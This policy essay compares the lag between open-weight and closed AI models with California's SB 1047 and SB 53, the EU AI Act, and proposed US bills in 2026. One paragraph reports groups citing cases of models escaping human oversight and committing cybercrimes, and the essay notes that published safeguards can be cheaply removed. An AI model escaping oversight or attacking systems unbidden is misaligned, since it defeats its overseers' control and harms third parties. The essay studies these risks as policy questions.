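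Zemlin's keynote gave a better estimate, three to six months. The same slide puts the gap at years in 2022, a year in 2024 and "weeks" in 2026, which contradicts its headline and makes the trend look steadier than it is. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in the summer of 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the count grows until a better open model is released. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

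In *Prediction*, Dborin used the gap on one index to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, the same day on which Raschka counted 93 days.

Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident.

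A delay matters most in cybersecurity, where the lag has been longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that two Chinese open models had matched closed models released four and five months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months in 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October, reported a longer gap. The two reports used different tests, so the gap may not have widened. But closed models leapt ahead in April with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's comparison covered closed models only up to February.

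### What a delay is worth

Zemlin wrote that people can neither "pause" nor "stop" open technology, but pausing and stopping are different. He may well be right that nobody can stop a capability from spreading in the long run. But a lag of several months is a pause, and a supporter of restrictions can accept everything he says about the history of science and still want that delay.

AISI treats the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If open models keep trailing by about half a year, the organizations that received Mythos Preview in April had that long to repair their software before criminals could download something similar. This only helps where people install the repairs, so a hospital that never updates its computers gains nothing from the extra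 months. Zemlin includes the same condition in his own slides, where he calls a flaw a closed door "IF THE FIXES ARE ADOPTED".

However, the existing lag isn't evidence that a law would work, because closed developers withhold their weights mostly for commercial reasons, not because a government ordered them to. A rule that made more companies withhold their weights would presumably lengthen the lag, but nobody knows by how much. It would also have to reach developers abroad, since much of the supply is Chinese. Zemlin's strongest point is that any such delay is temporary. Half a year after each new model, attackers have roughly the same tool, and a society that spent the time arguing about restrictions instead of fixing its software is no safer. This is a good reason to use the delay well, but it doesn't justify giving the delay up.

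### Who decides whether there are open models

Open models, unlike rain, depend on someone's decision, such as Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi's weights. Nagle and Yue found that every heavily used model in their data, open or closed, came from a company, and none from a university, a nonprofit or volunteers. They saw this as a challenge to the idea that communities make open models the way they make open-source software. The community can adapt a model, distill it and run it more cheaply, but so far it hasn't trained one that competes at the frontier.

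Companies that release open models can decide to keep later ones closed. Meta told the Geneva panel in 2024 that it could not promise to open everything. Much of the work Zemlin praised started from Alibaba's Qwen models, but in November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights.

Opening a model is also expensive. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits to developers cover less than half of the cost. Companies do it because they expect a return later, perhaps when other developers have built on their model. Zemlin predicts in his slides that models will become a commodity with shrinking margins. This prediction weakens his claim that open AI cannot be stopped, because the more accurate it is, the harder it becomes for anyone to recover the cost of training a model and giving it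 away.

His best answer is that companies open models for different reasons, so when one stops another may start. OpenAI, long the leading closed developer, released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, which Zemlin took as vindication. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon published Ergo's on December 1. Amazon can afford to give a model away because it rents out the computers that run it.

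Still, these suppliers aren't interchangeable. Ergo was the best American open model on December 3, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi. If the Chinese companies had not released their weights, open AI would have been about six months behind instead of three. It would have survived, because people could have kept using and improving the older models they had already downloaded.

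## The case against rules that burden open models

Even a restriction that worked could target the wrong people. Many opponents of AI safety laws argue that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave developers free to make and publish models. Zemlin took this view in Geneva when he said that legal duties belong with those who put open-source software to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that critics of SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, similarly objected to rules on how companies develop models "rather than harms caused by use".

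The argument depends on the users of a model knowing more about the risks in their setting than its developer does. A hospital that uses a model to sort X-rays knows what harm a mistake could do and can check the results, while the developer may not know the hospital exists. Mozilla (2024) made this point in a letter about SB 1047, written with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They compared the developer to the maker of a word processor, who can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

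Unlike a word processor, though, an AI model may make someone better at committing a crime, and it may act on its own. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told the US Senate that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They cited recent cases of models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. If a model breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, there is no harmful user for the law to punish. The groups therefore wanted binding government standards and independent tests before companies deploy a model, even internally.

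Each view can be right about different models. Rules on use suit a model that summarizes medical records, but they come too late for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. A law on models needs a way to distinguish the two kinds, and SB 1047 used the cost of training.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; and harms of similar gravity, including some caused by a model acting with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

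In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

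Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading American open-weight model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, too few for the bill to have covered it, so the dispute was about future models.

Suppose a company spent $150 million on 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and wanted to publish the weights. Before training, it would have had to protect the model against theft, prepare to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The tests would have had to account for what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards. If the remaining risk was unreasonable, the company could not have published the weights. If it did publish, it would have had to send the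 state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have checked its work each year.

The shutdown duty applied only to models and copies that the company controlled, so the company would have needed to be able to switch off its own servers, but not the copies on other people's machines.

A startup that downloaded the weights and spent $200,000 adapting the model to read medical records would have had no duties under the bill, although other laws would still have applied. If it had instead spent $30 million adapting the model with 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become a developer, with the same duties as the original company.

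The hardest case is a criminal who spends $200,000 removing the safeguards and then uses the model to attack a power grid. The original company would have been liable only if it had broken one of its duties, such as taking reasonable care, and its model had materially enabled the attack. The attorney general could then have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a later violation. Here, 10% would be $15 million if all the money was spent on computation. The company couldn't have used its license to pass this liability to whoever downloaded the model.

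The definition of "derivative" was badly drafted. Taken literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that worried both sides. People at the time read it the opposite way. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, for example, explained that responsibility would stay with the original model's developer if the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The separate duty to test for later modifications supports that reading, but a court might have had to settle the question.

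### The objections and Wiener's replies

Mozilla and its co-signers sent their letter on August 8, 2024, a week before Wiener announced his last major amendments. They found the bill's standard of "reasonable assurance" too open-ended, and doubted that a developer could identify tests that would show every modified version was safe. They also objected to the freedom the bill gave a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, to decide which models the law covered.

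Wiener had already answered some of the fears about open models. He told Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that the shutdown rule would apply only to models in the developer's possession, and that developers would not be responsible for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The August amendments went further, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from accident law. They also removed the Frontier Model Division, made the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning permanent, and allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

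Some criticism also misdescribed the bill. Opponents often claimed that developers would have to prove no possible use of their model could be catastrophic, but Brookings pointed out that even the earlier draft explicitly did not require full certainty.

The amendments didn't satisfy the main opponents. A coalition letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledged that supporters had made changes in good faith but said that regulating model development at all was a fundamental flaw. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the final vote, still warned of "serious harm" to open source. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI, called for a veto, saying the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development and would make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Its statement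 repeated concerns it had raised in May and did not discuss the August amendments.

The objection that survived the amendments concerns cheap modifications. Someone can remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have had to plan for it. A company with a closed model can take reasonable care by filtering requests, watching for abuse and closing accounts, but a company that has published its weights can't do this for the copies other people run. It would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe even without its safeguards. If the model failed this test, the bill would in effect have banned its open release.

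It is hard to see why keeping a model closed would be wrong if it could help cause mass casualties, and the AI Alliance did not explain. A better argument for the Alliance is that developers can't yet measure the danger reliably, so a cautious company's lawyers would keep safe models closed too. Nobody knows how often that would have happened.

The Linux Foundation was among the Alliance's founding members and collaborators, but Zemlin does not appear to have commented publicly on SB 1047 by name. His closest statement came shortly before Wiener introduced the bill, when he said on Intel's podcast that AI should be open, "including foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which others build. Any account of his views on the bill's thresholds or amendments would be a guess.

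### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention open source. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, which is close to Zemlin's view. He also gave a reason that runs against Zemlin's view, writing that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones and that a law based on size could give the public "a false sense of security".

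DeepSeek-R1 soon gave him a good example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token of text. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. But a law that judged models by their actual risk, as Newsom suggested, might cover more open models than SB 1047. Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

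Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). The new law mostly requires disclosure. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and release transparency reports. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which implies that developers will release others. Some duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

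SB 53 omits the full-shutdown requirement that critics had called a barrier to open source, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The company in the example would have to explain its precautions publicly, but it could publish the weights. SB 53 therefore leaves out the part of SB 1047 that treated open models more harshly in practice, as well as the part that could have stopped a dangerous release.

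The AI Alliance continued to oppose stronger state bills. In June 2025 it wrote to New York's legislative leaders against the RAISE Act (AI Alliance, 2025), which at that stage would have barred developers from deploying frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Europe's exemptions for open source

The European Union has written exemptions for open source into two laws. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both uses and models. An AI system under a free and open-source license is exempt from most of the rules on use, unless someone uses it for a prohibited purpose, a high-risk one such as screening job applicants, or one that requires disclosure, such as a chatbot.

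Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Under Article 53, the developer of an open model does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content. The summary addresses Zemlin's complaint that training data is the one closed layer of AI, although it reveals much less than the data itself would.

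The exemption from documentation does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds this threshold, and R1's base model is at about a third of it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream developer who modifies a model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. The startup with $200,000 would therefore avoid those duties in Europe, as it would have avoided a developer's duties under SB 1047.

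These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Europe has adopted a version of the rules the AI Alliance opposed in California, with a lower threshold, but it exempts most smaller open models from the paperwork.

The Cyber Resilience Act matters more to the Linux Foundation's own projects, because it sets security rules for all kinds of software and connected devices. The Commission's 2022 draft exempted open-source software outside "commercial activity", but left the term so broad that a project that charged for technical support might have counted as a manufacturer. In April 2023 Linux Foundation Europe joined the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source bodies in an open letter to the Commission. They warned of a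 "chilling effect" on open-source development and complained that lawmakers had hardly consulted open-source developers.

Lawmakers responded by creating a new category, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organization, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, a definition that fits foundations like Zemlin's. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in the software's development. It can't be fined. Companies that put the software into products they sell have heavier duties and must check the open-source components they use.

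When Zemlin asked the Geneva panel in May 2024 to put the burden downstream, the European Parliament had already approved a law that largely did so. The law has required manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Its article on stewards and most of its other provisions apply from December 11, 2027.

The episode supports Zemlin's allies on one point, because their objections to a badly written rule led to a better one. It is weaker evidence for his wider case, because the Act works only where a company sells a product.

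### The American dispute over open weights in 2026

The question became more urgent in the United States in the summer of 2026 because of China. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models amid talk of how to "fight Chinese AI". On July 24, the Linux Foundation and 24 other organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mozilla, responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X (Fortune, 2026).

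The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued against a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique but wanted targeted measures against unlawful copying from closed models.

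The concession weakens their case more than they admitted. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall published weights, so a government that waits for such a harm can protect people only from later models. The letter is convincing against a total ban, but it leaves open whether a developer should have to test a model before publishing it.

Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2. OpenAI and Google were absent at first but signed within days. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it wanted would remove everything that makes open models good.

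Three days after the letter, the Linux Foundation made its own case in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), much of it in the same words. It told policymakers that the important distinction was between "transparent and secure" and "opaque and unexamined" models, not between open and closed ones. That is a better test than openness alone, but many open-weight models would do badly on it because DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose little about how they make theirs.

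The foundation also cited a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, whose defenders could not use closed models to respond and relied on open ones. This is good evidence that defenders need some capable open models. In his only quoted remarks in the statement, Zemlin praised Nvidia's new alliance for securing AI with open tools and said that AI "deserves the same foundation" as open-source software. He did not comment there on a ban or any bill.

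In September, Congress advanced legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But members have also proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their main provisions. None of the three is law. The comparison mentions no special treatment for open models, so readers have to infer the likely effects on them from the general rules.

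The FRONTIER Act would probably burden open releases least. It would have independent organizations evaluate advanced models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), scaled duties to the developer's size and aimed to replace differing state rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so a developer might still have to comply with California's.

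Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that approved a closed model by mistake could order the company to withdraw it. Approval of an open model would be final in practice, so a careful regulator would want stronger evidence. However, open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, which would help their developers because the regulator would often have examined an equally capable model already.

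The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. For open models, the burden would depend largely on whether that liability covered copies that strangers had modified and were running abroad. Wiener spent much of 2024 negotiating this question. If Congress left it unclear, a company like Amazon might reasonably stop publishing weights.

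All three bills would also be easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. Moonshot could keep publishing Kimi's weights from Beijing, and Americans could download them unless Congress also restricted their use. If American companies stopped releasing weights while Chinese ones continued, American users of open models would depend even more on China, the outcome the July letter's signatories wanted to avoid.

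The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open developers stay three to six months behind closed developers, they will have published models as capable as today's best closed ones well before then.
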